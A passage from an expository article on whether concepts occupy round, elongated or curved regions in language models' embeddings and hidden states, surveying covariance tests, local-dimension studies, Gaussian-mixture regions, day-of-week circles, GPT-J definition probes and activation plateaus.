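| Distance from the middle to the boundary | Equal in every direction | Varies | Varies | Varies |

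A bounded polytope would resemble a cell in most of these tests, but it would end at some distance in every direction.

The boundary test can clearly distinguish a ball from a region with flat walls. If two points on the surface of a ball of radius 1 are 1.26 apart, their midpoint is 0.22 inside the surface. If the two points were on the same flat wall, their midpoint would be exactly on the boundary.

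A researcher can best measure distances to the boundary by moving towards particular competing words. From (2, 0.5) in the three-token example, the boundary of the "robin" cell is 1.06 away towards "sparrow" and 2.01 away towards "chair", and there is no boundary in the direction of "robin". Random directions would be a poor choice in thousands of dimensions because they are nearly parallel to every wall. Distances along them may therefore vary little, and even a very uneven cell could look round.

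Normalisation turns both a ball and a half-space into a round cap on the same sphere, so no test at that point in the model can distinguish them. A researcher can still distinguish a cap from a cell by measuring angles, because a cap extends equally far in every direction from its middle and a cell usually doesn't.

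## Whether regions are round, elongated or curved

A ball can enclose a category without matching its shape, as with the five invented birds in a row. Testing whether a category's region is round therefore requires measuring how far its members spread in each direction.

### Measuring the spread in each direction

The standard tool for measuring a region's shape is the covariance matrix, a table of how much a set of vectors varies along each dimension and how much each pair of dimensions varies together. Researchers calculate it by subtracting the category's centroid from each word's vector, multiplying the resulting coordinates in pairs, and averaging each product over all the words.

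For "robin" (3, 4), "sparrow" (4, 3) and "eagle" (5, 5), subtracting the centroid (4, 4) leaves (−1, 0), (0, −1) and (1, 1). The variance along each dimension is 2/3, and the covariance between the two dimensions is 1/3. The eigenvalues of the covariance matrix, which are the variances along the principal components, are 1 along the diagonal (1, 1) and 1/3 along the diagonal (1, −1). The birds therefore spread √3 ≈ 1.7 times as far along the first diagonal as along the second.

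In a perfectly round region, all the eigenvalues are equal. The participation ratio summarises them as an effective number of directions:

(sum of the eigenvalues)² / (sum of the squared eigenvalues)

| Invented birds | Variance in the widest direction | Variance at right angles to it | Participation ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Five in a row | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Robin, sparrow and eagle | 1 | 0.33 | 1.6 |
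| Four at the corners of a square | 1 | 1 | 2 |

Another common summary is the number of principal components that together account for some share of the variance, such as 95%.

### What 50 words can show

The vectors of 50 birds vary around their mean in at most 49 independent directions. In a space of 4,096 dimensions, the measured variance in the other 4,047 directions is therefore zero, whatever the true shape of the bird region. The covariance matrix has about 8.4 million separate entries, but the 50 vectors contain only about 205,000 numbers. The participation ratio can't exceed 49, so a low value doesn't show that the region is flat.

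Even the eigenvalues that aren't zero are misleading. Suppose that a region is a perfectly round Gaussian cloud with a variance of 1 in every direction. The principal components are the directions in which these particular words happen to vary most, so the largest eigenvalues include a good deal of luck. For n words in d dimensions, the Marchenko–Pastur law from random matrix theory puts the non-zero eigenvalues roughly between (1 − √(d/n))² and (1 + √(d/n))²:

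| Words | Dimensions | Smallest non-zero eigenvalue | Largest eigenvalue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 10 | 0.31 | 2.1 |
| 50 | 4,096 | 65 | 101 |
| 50,257 | 4,096 | 0.51 | 1.7 |

The true value is 1 in every case. With 50 words in 4,096 dimensions, the eigenvalues are so large because all the variance has to fit into 49 directions.

Real elongation can also go unnoticed. A single wide direction stands out among the eigenvalues only if its variance is more than about 1 + √(d/n) times that of the others, which is about 10 for n = 50 words in d = 4,096 dimensions. If the bird region were three times as wide in one direction as in each of the others, its variance in that direction would be only nine times as large, and a sample of 50 birds would usually look the same as one from a round region.

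A researcher can detect stronger elongation by finding the widest direction among 25 of the birds, then measuring how much the other 25 vary along it. If the region is round, the second group will vary about as much in that direction as in any other. If a single direction accounts for a tenth of the region's variance, the second group will vary hundreds of times more along it than along a typical direction.

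Fifty bird names are enough to estimate, to within about 20%, the variance along a direction chosen in advance, such as one that runs from small animals to large ones. So a short word list can show that a region is elongated, but not that it is round in all 4,096 dimensions.

In *The Geometry of Concepts*, Li, Michaud and colleagues (2025) found that the vectors sparse autoencoders had learned for Gemma-2-2B, each a candidate for a concept, form an elongated cloud, which they call a "fractal cucumber". The eigenvalues of the cloud's covariance matrix fell much more steeply than those of a round Gaussian cloud, roughly as a power of their rank. The exponent was −0.47 in layer 12, which implies that the cloud is about three times as wide in its widest direction as in its hundredth widest. In layers 0 and 24 the exponent was about −0.25, and the cloud was less elongated.

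However, the shape of a whole cloud is weak evidence for the shapes of the regions inside it. Two round clusters side by side make an elongated cloud, and many elongated clusters could make a round one if they point in different directions.

### The local dimension of token embeddings

A different approach is to count the tokens within a given distance of one token. If tokens are spread evenly over a flat sheet, doubling the distance quadruples the count. If they evenly fill a three-dimensional space, doubling the distance multiplies the count by eight. The slope of a graph of log count against log distance is therefore the local dimension.

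In *Token Embeddings Violate the Manifold Hypothesis*, Robinson, Dey and Chiang (2025) used these slopes to test whether token embeddings lie on a manifold, a smooth surface with the same number of dimensions everywhere. They rejected the manifold hypothesis for a token if the slope changed significantly as the distance grew. They also tested a looser model, the fibre bundle, in which the slope may fall but not rise. A rope is a rough analogy, because it has three dimensions up close but looks like a line from far away.

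| Model | Tokens | Tokens that fail the manifold test | Local dimension at short distances (middle half of tokens) | Local dimension at longer distances (middle half of tokens) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 50,257 | 68 | 20–531 | 8–32 |
| Llemma 7B | 32,016 | 33 | 4,096 | 8–14 |
| Mistral 7B | 32,016 | 40 | 9–220 | 5–9 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 50,254 | 54 | 2–235 | 2–145 |

Only about one token in a thousand failed the stricter test, but a single failure is enough to reject the hypothesis that a model's tokens form a manifold. Every model except Pythia also had tokens that failed the looser test. Robinson and colleagues conclude from the wide range of local dimensions that none of the four vocabularies forms a single manifold.

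This is weak evidence about the shape of concepts. Most of the tokens that fail are word fragments or tokens that can only begin a word, rather than words like "robin". The slope equals the dimension only if tokens are evenly spread, so a round cluster that is denser in the middle could produce different slopes at different points. Llemma's value of 4,096 is the number of dimensions in its embedding space, and may be the highest value the method can return. When nearly all tokens are almost equally far away, the count rises from a few tokens to almost all of them within a narrow range of distances, which makes the slope extremely steep. Robinson and colleagues acknowledge that a failed test can also mean that the surface is smooth but sharply curved.

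The conjecture doesn't require the whole vocabulary to form one smooth surface. Separate balls with different numbers of dimensions would fail the test too.

Lee, Weber and colleagues (2025), in *Shared Global and Local Geometry of Language Model Embeddings*, measured local dimension with principal components instead. For each token, they took the 1,200 nearest neighbours and counted the components needed to account for 95% of their variance. These are some of the results for GPT-2 Medium, which has 1,024 dimensions:

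| Starting point | Some nearest neighbours | Local dimension |
|---|---|---|
| "56" | 57, 58, 54 | 508 |
| "police" | cops, Officers, NYPD | 577 |
| "Nissan" | Mazda, Hyundai, Toyota | 599 |
| Random vector among the tokens | ranch, aval, neighb | 605 |
| Point in a random Gaussian cloud | – | 611 |
| "Z" | ze, zag, zig | 616 |
| "oit" | Ire, mathemat, yip | 635 |

Tokens with low values tended to have neighbours with related meanings, though Lee and colleagues judged this by reading examples rather than by a score. They also interpret the values as a sign that the embeddings lie on a lower-dimensional manifold, but the result for the random cloud is evidence against this. With unlimited data, a round cloud in 1,024 dimensions would need 973 components to reach 95% of its variance. With 1,200 points it needs only 611, because a sample of that size gives unequal eigenvalues even when the cloud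 is round. The lowest value in the table, 508, is only 17% below 611.

The neighbourhood of "Nissan" is therefore almost as round as random data, but it isn't the region for car brands. The vocabulary contains far fewer than 1,200 car brands, so most of the neighbours must be something else. A smaller neighbourhood would fit the category better but would contain too few tokens to show its shape.

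### One word as a cloud of hidden states

Hidden states avoid this shortage of data, because a word can have a different hidden state in every sentence that contains it. *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* defines a concept as the whole cloud of these vectors and makes no assumption about its shape. The experiments used 40 words, with 100 Wikipedia passages for each, in 23 models. The pattern of similarities within the clouds was much the same in different models at matching depths, with agreement above 0.7 on a scale from 0 to 1 for most pairs of models.

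A second experiment measured how the hidden states of about 1,000 words change with the prompt. It compared each word's hidden state after "Thinking of the following concept" with its hidden state after five other openings, such as "Thinking of a typical situation involving". If a new opening moved every hidden state by the same amount in the same direction, a category's region would keep its shape and only its centre would change.

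The published figures imply that words moved partly together, although the paper emphasises that each word moves in its own way. A word's movement was typically about 38 to 50 degrees from the average direction, compared with about 90 degrees for unrelated directions, so roughly 40% to 60% of the squared movement was along a direction that all the words shared. With a new opening, this shared movement would shift the whole bird region, and the rest would change its shape.

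The individual part of each word's movement depended on the word's meaning. Concrete words stayed closer to the average direction than abstract words, with correlations of −0.21 to −0.41 between concreteness and the angle from the average. Words with many close neighbours in meaning moved less. So the region for a set of abstract words may change shape more between prompts than the region for birds.

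### Regions with a centre and ten directions

The most detailed description of regions among hidden states comes from Shafran and colleagues, whose steering experiments improved on sparse autoencoders. They modelled the hidden states as a mixture of Gaussian regions, using a method called a mixture of factor analysers. A hidden state x in region k has the form

x = μₖ + Wₖz + ε

Here μₖ is the region's centroid. Wₖ is a table of ten directions, and z contains ten numbers that give the position along each direction. The last term, ε, is random noise in each coordinate. The region's covariance is

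Cₖ = WₖWₖᵀ + Ψ

where Ψ contains the noise variances, which are the same for all regions. If Wₖ were zero and the noise variances were equal, the region would be round. Otherwise it is usually an ellipsoid, a ball stretched or squashed in some directions.

The mixture gives each region a weight πₖ, its share of all hidden states. The probability that a hidden state belongs to region k is

Rₖ(x) = πₖN(x | μₖ, Cₖ) / Σ πⱼN(x | μⱼ, Cⱼ)

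where N is the height of the Gaussian bell curve at x and the sum runs over all the regions.

Suppose two equally common regions lie in two dimensions, with a noise variance of 0.25 in each coordinate. Region A has its centroid at (4, 4) and stretches along the direction (2, 0), which gives it a variance of 4.25 horizontally and 0.25 vertically. Region B is round, with its centroid at (7, 6). The point (7, 4) is 3 units from A's centroid and 2 from B's, so k-means would assign it to B. The mixture assigns it to A with a probability of 99.6%, because A, unlike B, stretches toward the point.

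Shafran and colleagues trained 12 mixtures, each on 100 million hidden states from a large collection of text called The Pile. They used two layers each of Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B, with 1,000, 8,000 or 32,000 regions. They chose the starting centroids with K-means, then adjusted the centroids, directions, noise and weights to maximize the probability of the hidden states.

### What the regions contain

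Some regions are narrow, containing mostly uses of one token, such as "National". Others are broad and cover a theme, such as films. A language model assigned these labels by classifying text samples, so they describe a region's topic rather than its width in space. As the number of regions increased, Gemma's became mostly narrow, while Llama's were still mostly broad with 32,000 regions.

The directions within a region often separate narrower topics. In one Llama region, moving towards the centroid made words such as "thriller", "horror" and "sitcom" more likely. One direction in that region favoured "fantasy" and "RPG", another favoured "television" and "series", and a third favoured "detective" and "espionage". In the region for "National", one direction favoured sports words and another favoured words such as "Commission" and "Congress".

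Broad themes such as emotion often extend over several neighbouring regions. Of the sampled regions, 36% shared a theme with at least two of their three nearest neighbours, and 20% with all three. Comparing these figures with those for randomly chosen regions would show how much of this theme sharing is due to closeness. If the pattern holds, a single ball around such a group would also include the space between its regions.

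### Finding and changing information in a region

Shafran and colleagues also tested whether their regions could locate a particular piece of information, such as the continent a place is on. In this kind of test, the experimenter copies the relevant part of a hidden state from one prompt to another and checks whether the model's answer changes as expected. The table gives the percentage of correct results. DAS is a method that learns the relevant directions from labelled examples:

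| Information | Gemma: autoencoder | Gemma: regions | Gemma: DAS | Llama: autoencoder | Llama: regions | Llama: DAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Continent | 71.7 | **85.7** | 84.2 | 70.6 | **81.6** | 81.1 |
| Language | 58.9 | 64.0 | **69.7** | 56.8 | 67.3 | **69.1** |
| Country | 56.1 | 60.0 | **67.7** | 57.6 | 62.8 | **64.1** |
| Position of the right answer in a multiple-choice question | 64.9 | 80.2 | **92.0** | 65.6 | 70.5 | **91.7** |

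The regions beat sparse autoencoders every time. This may be partly because Shafran and colleagues trained new mixtures of 25 to 250 regions on the benchmark's examples, while the autoencoders were general-purpose.

Using only the centroids in Gemma hardly changed the scores for places, which suggests that a centroid is enough to identify a continent. But a model with a single region, and so only one centroid, matched the full mixture on places too, so it must have used directions instead. The results for places therefore fit equally well whether continents are regions or directions.

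The multiple-choice task gives better evidence for a mixture of regions. Gemma's score fell from 80% to 39% when the method used only centroids, and to 35% when it used a single region, so the method needed both several regions and the variation inside them. However, an answer's position on a list is not much like a concept such as "bird".

The number of regions made no consistent difference to steering. Moving a hidden state part of the way to a centroid scored twice as high on average as adding the centroid to it (0.24 compared with 0.12, on a scale from 0 to 2). Shafran and colleagues interpret this as evidence that a centroid is a location rather than a direction. But adding a centroid also adds what all hidden states have in common, so a fairer test of directions would first subtract the mean of all hidden states from the centroid. Text steered towards centroids matched the intended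 concept better than text steered with autoencoders, but it was less fluent.

### Why the mixture can't test its own shapes

The mixture represents every region as an ellipsoid because its equations allow no other shape. It would cover a ring with several short ellipsoids placed end to end. Shafran and colleagues also chose the number ten themselves, to capture the main variation without making training too slow.

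One of their comparisons suggests that the regions are not round. They measured how closely each method could reproduce 10 million hidden states from Wikipedia. Replacing each state with its nearest k-means centroid gave 1.3 to 1.5 times the squared error of the mixture, which also uses the state's position along the ten directions. Those directions therefore remove about 23% to 33% of the error. In a round region with Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, any ten directions would account for only 0.4% of the variance.

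This suggests that the regions are far from round in the full space, though the comparison is rough because the two methods divide the hidden states differently. A region could still be round within a subspace of about 30 to 43 dimensions and have no width in the others, since ten directions would then account for the same share of the variance. A region that combines several round clusters could also look elongated.

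A direct test would be to train a second mixture with the same number of regions but force each to be round. If the ellipsoids gave much higher probability to hidden states not used in training than the round regions did, after allowing for the ellipsoids' extra parameters, that would be good evidence that the regions are elongated.

### Days and months in a circle

Some concepts are curved. The clearest examples come from Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024), in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, who found that hidden states for the days of the week lie in order around a circle in GPT-2 and Mistral 7B, as do those for the months. They found the circles in three steps:

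1. Group the directions learned by a sparse autoencoder by cosine similarity.
2. Rebuild each hidden state using only the directions in one group.
3. Plot the results along their principal components and look for shapes that don't split into simpler parts.

The result is informative because the seven days lie on a circle in a single plane, in calendar order, whereas almost any seven points in thousands of dimensions lie on a common sphere. The order is unlikely to be chance, because seven points can be arranged around a circle in 360 different orders, counting clockwise and anticlockwise as the same. For the 12 months, there are nearly 20 million possible orders.

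The models also use these circles. Engels and colleagues gave them problems such as "Two days from Monday is". Mistral 7B answered 31 of 49 correctly and Llama 3 8B answered 29. On similar problems about months, Mistral answered 125 of 144 correctly and Llama answered 143. The researchers then moved a hidden state to another day's place on the circle and replaced the rest of the state with an average. In early layers, this changed the answer almost as much as replacing the whole hidden state with one for the other day.

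A circle would pass the covariance test for roundness. If the seven days of the week were evenly spaced on a circle of radius 1, their variance would be 0.5 in both directions of the plane, so their participation ratio would be 2, the same as for a filled disc. A researcher could tell the two shapes apart by measuring distances from the centre, because a quarter of a filled disc lies within half its radius and none of the days would. This check works only after the researcher has found the plane, because in thousands of dimensions even a filled ball has almost none of its volume near its centre.

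A ball around the centre of the circle might still enclose all seven days, but the centre would be a poor prototype because it is equally far from every day and not near any of them.

### Seven spokes instead of a ring

It is less clear whether the circle is continuous. In ordinary text, Engels and colleagues found clusters at the seven days of the week and nothing between them. However, "very early on Monday" shifted Monday's hidden state towards Sunday, and "very late on Monday" shifted it towards Tuesday, which suggested that the gaps might represent times of day.

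Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim (2026) tested this idea in *Spokes, not a Ring*, mainly in Llama-3.1-8B. Clock times moved the hidden states by at most 6.3 degrees around the circle, while neighbouring days are 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", caused shifts of similar size. They then moved the hidden state up to halfway towards the next or previous day in sentences such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around", which changed the model's predicted hour by less than 0.02 hours. Moving the hidden state equally far out of the circle's plane, in the directions associated with early and late times, changed the predicted hour by one to two hours.

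Gupta and colleagues also analysed about 33,000 short excerpts from web pages, each ending in the name of a day. The hidden states for a single day were typically 0.65 circle radii from their centre, and neighbouring days were 0.90 radii apart, so the clusters seemed to blur together. When the researchers put all seven days into each excerpt in turn, they found that the preceding text mostly moved the seven hidden states together. This shared movement accounted for about 87% of the squared spread. After they subtracted it, the spread fell to 0.23 radii and seven separate clusters appeared. A researcher who pooled hidden states from different sentences would therefore greatly overestimate the size of each day's region.

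Even the regions for individual days may not be round. Gupta and colleagues wrote sentences that were uncertain about the day, such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", and measured the hidden state at the full stop. They describe the days as spokes because, as the sentences became less certain, the hidden states moved towards the centre of the circle along the line for one of the two days, rather than around the circle from one day to the other. When the two days were equally likely, the hidden states were 21% to 27% closer to the centre than when the sentence was certain.

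Days have only seven values, with gaps between them that a continuous concept such as colour might fill. We also don't know how common curved concepts are. Engels and colleagues searched 1,000 groups of directions in GPT-2 and ranked them with an automatic score. The groups for days, years and months came 9th, 15th and 28th. They could interpret few of the other high-scoring groups, and couldn't tell whether curved concepts are rare or their method had missed them.

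## Moving a vector and asking the model what it means

An experimenter can test interior meaning in three steps:

1. Replace a word's token embedding in a prompt with an unused point some distance away.
2. Let the model complete the prompt, for example with a definition.
3. Repeat at greater distances and record how long the original meaning lasts.

The main tests of this kind are the experiments on GPT-J that mwatkins began in 2023. mwatkins used the prompt "A typical definition of '…' would be", or a close variant, and put the chosen point where the word's embedding would go. GPT-J always continued with the most likely token, so each point had a single definition.

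### Ten words pushed in random directions

mwatkins chose ten single-token words that GPT-J could define well, including "trumpet", "thief" and "DNA". They added 100 vectors in random directions to each word's embedding at each of seven lengths from 0.1 to 4.6, which produced 700 definitions per word. For comparison, most tokens are about 1 unit from the overall centroid and 1.42 from each other. mwatkins then counted how many definitions contained an obvious keyword.

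The counts fell gradually as the displacement grew, with no clear edge, and the curves were similar for many of the words. Circular definitions, which use the word itself, became more common at middle distances and then less common at larger ones. Some traces of the original meaning remained even at a displacement of 4.6.

When mwatkins rescaled the displaced points to the original token's distance from the overall centroid, the meaning faded at much shorter distances from the token, and almost none of it remained beyond 1 unit.

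When mwatkins started from random points, most definitions stayed identical within a distance of 0.1 and then changed gradually, much as they did around tokens. The fading around "trumpet" is therefore weak evidence that training gave the word a region of its own.

### How far a word's meaning extends

In *Mapping the semantic void II* (2024), mwatkins moved points along straight lines instead. One set of lines ran from the overall centroid through the embedding of each of ten words and far beyond. The embedding for "broccoli" is about 1 unit from the centroid. As the point moved inwards, GPT-J still defined it as a vegetable at 0.53 units, but at 0.51 defined it as a member of the British Royal Family, and closer in as just a member of a group. As the point moved outwards, GPT-J defined it as a vegetable until about 145 units.

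Other lines joined every pair of the ten words. The definition usually switched from one word's meaning to the other's about halfway along, sometimes after becoming vague. mwatkins had hoped to find blends of the two meanings but mostly found "a hard border". The few exceptions included a point between "Laos" and "trumpet" that the model defined as a kind of trumpet used in the traditional music of Laos and Cambodia, and one between "purple" and "trumpet" that it defined as a trumpet-shaped flower, usually red or purple.

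These results can be combined to show how far a word's meaning extends in different directions:

| Direction of movement from the word | Approximate distance at which the meaning is lost |
|---|---|
| Towards the overall centroid | 0.4 to 0.5 |
| Towards another word | 0.7 |
| Random, at a constant distance from the centroid | 1 |
| Random, without rescaling | Traces remain at 4.6 |
| Directly away from the centroid | From 118 for "Laos" to 227 for "trumpet" |

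If the region were a ball, the distances would be the same in every direction. They differ too much to be explained by the tests' different criteria, though the random tests looked for any trace of the meaning and the line tests looked for a change of definition. A ball of radius 4 around "trumpet" would also contain nearly the whole vocabulary. The region looks more like a cone or one of the cells described earlier, with boundaries close by in the direction of other words and much more room on the outside.

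This applies to single words, and a category's region could have a different shape. But it shows that a radius measured in random directions can be several times too large in the directions that matter.

### What GPT-J makes of random points

mwatkins also asked GPT-J to define 1,000 random points between 0.9 and 1.1 units from the overall centroid, where over 95% of its tokens are. Nearly all the definitions were vague:

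| Theme | Share of definitions |
|---|---|
| Belonging to a group, such as "a person who is a member of a group" | 62.9% |
| Being able to do something | 13.4% |
| Making something, such as a hole or a payment | 10.5% |
| Being in some state | 6.9% |

Only eight of the 1,000 definitions fell outside the themes that mwatkins had found in earlier tests. Definitions of specific things, such as broccoli or transistors, almost never appeared.

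The first experiments had sampled 100 points at each of 112 distances from the centroid. mwatkins found that the model defined the centroid as "a person who is not a member of a group". The definitions were most varied at 5 to 10 units, well beyond the tokens, and included small round objects, animals and pieces of cloth. Beyond about 500 units, most definitions were about group membership again.

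### Why meaning fades sooner at a constant distance

Two calculations that are not in mwatkins's posts help to explain the difference between the free and rescaled displacements.

The first rewrites the earlier formula for the rescaled distances in terms of an angle. A random displacement of length r turns the token's vector from the overall centroid by about arctan r, so after rescaling the new point is about

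2 sin(½ arctan r)

from the token. The predictions were within about 3% of mwatkins's measurements for the longer displacements, and for a displacement of 0.1 both distances are 0.0996.

The definitions disappeared at a distance of 1, where the formula gives a turn of 60 degrees. The cosine of 60 degrees is 0.5, so the part of the vector that still points towards the token is half its original length.

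The second calculation measures the displaced embedding from the origin and compares the lengths of its parts. The embedding is the sum of the overall centroid (1.718 units long), the token's offset from the centroid (1 unit) and the displacement. The three are nearly at right angles, so for a free displacement of 4.6 the full length is √(1.718² + 1² + 4.6²) = 5.01. The token's offset is 20% of that length, and the centroid is 34%.

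Rescaling shrinks the token's part and the displacement together until their combined length is 1 again. The token's part falls to 0.21 units, while the centroid's part stays at 1.718. The full length is now 1.99, so the token's part is 11% of it and the centroid's part is 86%.

| Displacement | Token's part, free | Centroid's part, free | Token's part, rescaled | Centroid's part, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
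| 0 | 50% | 86% | 50% | 86% |
| 0.85 | 46% | 79% | 38% | 86% |
| 1.6 | 39% | 67% | 27% | 86% |
| 2.35 | 32% | 56% | 20% | 86% |
| 4.6 | 20% | 34% | 11% | 86% |

(The percentages in a row don't add up to 100% because lengths at right angles combine by Pythagoras's theorem.)

The token's share alone doesn't explain the contrast, because it is 20% both for a free displacement of 4.6, where traces of the meaning remain, and for a rescaled displacement of 2.35, where almost none remain. The centroid's share differs between the two cases. With free displacements, the token's part is always 58% as long as the centroid's part, but with rescaling this ratio drops from 58% to 12%.

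GPT-J therefore seems to stop defining the word when the centroid's part is too large relative to the token's part. The line tests fit this explanation. On the way to the centroid, definitions became generic when the token's part was about 0.5 to 0.6 of its original length. Halfway between two words, each word's part is half its original length. The variety of definitions for random points 5 to 10 units out also fits, because the centroid's share there is only 17% to 32%.

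But the calculation can't explain why GPT-J associates the centroid with people and groups, or why the generic definitions return at very large distances, where the centroid's share is almost zero.

### The dispute over layer normalisation

Several readers suspected that layer normalisation caused the strange definitions. GPT-J rescales vectors before its layers process them, so one reader argued that embeddings are meaningful only after this step.

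Normalisation alone can't explain why the definitions change at the far ends of the lines. Between 145 and 1,000 units from the centroid, the "broccoli" vector turns by less than one degree, so its normalised version hardly changes. Yet the model's definition changes from a vegetable to a member of a group.

A reader of *Mapping the semantic void II* proposed an explanation that involves length as well, though they hadn't tested it:

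1. An early layer adds a marker to the word's vector, which identifies it as the word to be defined.
2. A later layer looks for the marker and copies the word's meaning to the end of the prompt.
3. If the word's vector is extremely long, the marker is tiny in comparison, and normalisation shrinks it to almost nothing.
4. The later layer finds no word to define, so the model falls back on a generic definition.

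mwatkins called this the best explanation so far, but later replied that a new result made it less plausible. When the prompt contained nothing between the quotation marks, GPT-J still answered "A person who is a member of a group". This prompt used only ordinary tokens, with no unusually long or short vectors. The base version of GPT-4 gave similar answers.

The reply shows that the model can give generic definitions without unusual vectors. However, it doesn't refute the reader's explanation that the model responds as if the word were missing. An empty pair of quotation marks is a prompt with a missing word, so the explanation would predict the same answer. Normalisation could still be what makes a very long vector look like a missing word.

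In a follow-up, *What's up with all the non-Mormons?* (2024), mwatkins tested sixteen base models with 70 million to 12 billion parameters, including GPT-2, Pythia, Mistral and OpenLLaMa models. All of them produced definitions about group membership. Eight defined some random points as a person who is not a member of the Mormon church, and two of these defined the empty string the same way.

Two commenters offered explanations that don't depend on the geometry of the embedding space. One pointed out that always choosing the most likely next token produces long phrases in which each word is predictable, even if the whole phrase is odd. The other suggested that the model starts with a common form of definition, retrieves no details about the word, and continues with whatever usually comes next. On either view, a generic definition probably means that the model couldn't match that point to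 a particular word, and we shouldn't read it as the meaning of a region.

### Between apples and bananas

Most of mwatkins's lines joined unrelated words, so they left one concept and entered another. Points between two members of the same category are a more direct test of whether the space inside a concept keeps that concept's meaning. In *Language Models Are Implicitly Continuous*, Marro, Evangelista and colleagues (2025) replaced a word with points on the line between the embeddings of "apples" and "bananas". They used more than one prompt and several newer models, including Llama 3 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Mistral 7B.

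The points between "apples" and "bananas" in Llama 3's embedding space did not match any other token. Llama 3's answer to whether the points were red changed smoothly from "yes" near apples to "no" near bananas, while its answer to whether they were fruit was "yes" for every point. It also continued the sentence "Alice bought some … at the" sensibly for every point.

Llama 3, Mistral and the first Gemma gave "green" as the most common colour near the middle between apple and banana, and Gemma 2 partly did. Marro and colleagues conclude that these models represent a fruit between the two that is neither red nor yellow. A simpler possibility is that green is a likely second choice for both fruits, so it becomes the top answer when red and yellow each become less likely.

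This is some of the best evidence that points inside the region have meaning at the input, because the models keep treating unused points as fruit while more specific properties change. It doesn't favour a ball over other convex regions, and it provides little evidence about points off the line, which make up nearly all of the region.

### Outputs that hold steady and then jump

Researchers have also moved hidden states and measured the change in the model's output, without asking for definitions. In Apollo Research's *Activation plateaus & sensitive directions in GPT2* (2024), Heimersheim and Mendel tested the prediction that small displacements should hardly affect the output of a model that stores more features than it has dimensions, because such a model would need to correct small errors. They found these "plateaus" in GPT-2, and pushing towards a feature changed the output sooner than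 pushing in a random direction.

In *Characterizing stable regions in the residual stream of LLMs*, Janiak, Karwowski and colleagues (2024) studied the boundaries between such regions. They took two prompts that differed only in the last word, such as "The house at the end of the street was very" and "The house at the end of the street was in". They recorded the last word's hidden state after the first layer for both prompts. Then they replaced one state with each of 50 evenly spaced points on the line to the other and measured how far the final hidden state moved.

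For such dissimilar pairs, the output barely changed at first, jumped near the middle, and barely changed again. For similar pairs, such as "a cloud of mist" and "a cloud of dust", it changed at a fairly constant rate. The researchers then tested 1,000 pairs of unrelated ten-token prompts from English books on Qwen2 and OLMo models with 0.5 to 7 billion parameters. The jumps were sharper in larger models and became sharper during training, while untrained models showed almost none. They saw similar results in GPT, Pythia, Phi and Llama models, but not in Gemma.

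Janiak and colleagues suggest that the stable regions correspond to differences in meaning, but their examples fit better with differences in what the model predicts next. One of their dissimilar pairs ends in "call her" and "call him", which are close in meaning but led to different predictions ("mom" and a full stop). A pair ending in "pages of" and "pages in" counted as similar. The straight lines for similar pairs are also ambiguous, because the researchers divided each change by the pair's total change. This hides whether the total was small, as it should be if both prompts are in the same stable region.

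In *Activation plateaus*, Shinkle and Heimersheim (2025) traced the jumps in GPT-2 Large to the feedforward parts of its layers, which process each token's vector separately. The plateaus disappeared when they held the output of these parts constant, but doing the same to the attention parts, which bring in information from other tokens, had little effect. The plateaus developed gradually over many layers. They were also almost unchanged in a version of the model without layer normalisation, although its developers had made that version by retraining a model that originally had layer normalisation.

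### Random and meaningful directions

Random displacements can make a region seem larger than it is. In 4,096 dimensions, a random displacement of 4.6 units moves a point only about 4.6/√4,096 = 0.07 units towards or away from any particular word. GPT-J could still sometimes recognise "trumpet" after such a displacement, even though moving 0.7 units directly towards another word was usually enough to change the definition.

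Other models are also more sensitive to meaningful directions. *Features that Make a Difference* (2024) reports that, from the third layer on, moving a vector along the difference between two real hidden states changes the output faster than moving it in a random direction.

In *Evidence for feature-specific error correction in LLMs*, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) measured the shape of the plateau's edge in six models, including Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B. They found directions for concepts such as gender by averaging the differences between hidden states for matched sentences like "He ran home" and "She ran home". They then turned other hidden states towards one concept, another concept and mixtures of the two, and recorded the angle at which the output had changed by a set amount.

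They summarised each edge with an exponent, p. If p is 2, the edge is an ellipse, and mixtures break the plateau as easily as single concepts do when each direction is measured in units of its own breaking point. If p is higher, mixtures have to go further to break it, and the edge approaches a square as p grows. In Gemma 2 9B, the median p was 2.30 for pairs of concept directions and 2.02 for random directions. Values for concept directions were also above 2 in the other five models.

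With p = 2.3, an even mixture has to go only about 5% further than a single concept to reach the edge, so the edge is close to an ellipse. This is not evidence for a ball, because measuring each direction in its own units would make a long, thin ellipse look the same as a circle. The researchers also acknowledge that plateaus may reflect a general robustness that the model learned rather than error correction.

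### Basins among hidden states

More recent evidence suggests that the stable regions fit closely together. In *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026) moved hidden states around circles centred on the origin, keeping their length constant. They passed each point through several layers of Llama, OLMo and Qwen models and measured how quickly the output moved. Where the output moves slowly, the layers pull nearby points together. The researchers call these regions basins.

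Two real hidden states usually had a fast-moving barrier between them, while two artificial ones generally shared a single basin, even when the artificial vectors had the same mean and covariance as real ones. Barrier height distinguished real pairs from artificial ones with an AUC of 0.938 to 0.996. Similarly, GPT-J gave the same few definitions for most random points, although those points were input vectors rather than hidden states.

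Some basins correspond to a concept. In Llama, hidden states from English, Chinese and Greek text fell into three separate basins. To test whether aiming for a basin helps with steering, Finlayson and colleagues moved hidden states from English text towards Chinese and checked whether the most likely next token was Chinese:

| Choice of steering strength | Chinese tokens, Wikipedia | Chinese tokens, other web text |
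|---|---|---|
| Full difference between the two languages' centroids | 59.2% | 58.6% |
| Best single strength in earlier tests | 68.1% | 74.8% |
| Strength that reaches the lowest point of the next basin | 69.1% | 77.9% |
| Best possible strength for each case | 79.1% | 82.4% |

Aiming for the basin worked best of the three practical methods, though only slightly better than using a well-chosen fixed strength. Points that came from no real text produced the intended language, which supports the idea that points inside a region carry its meaning, for a concept as broad as a language. The basins were not equal balls, because English took up much more of the space than the other two languages, and the barriers between the three formed a T shape, as walls between neighbouring cells might.

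### A stricter test for birds

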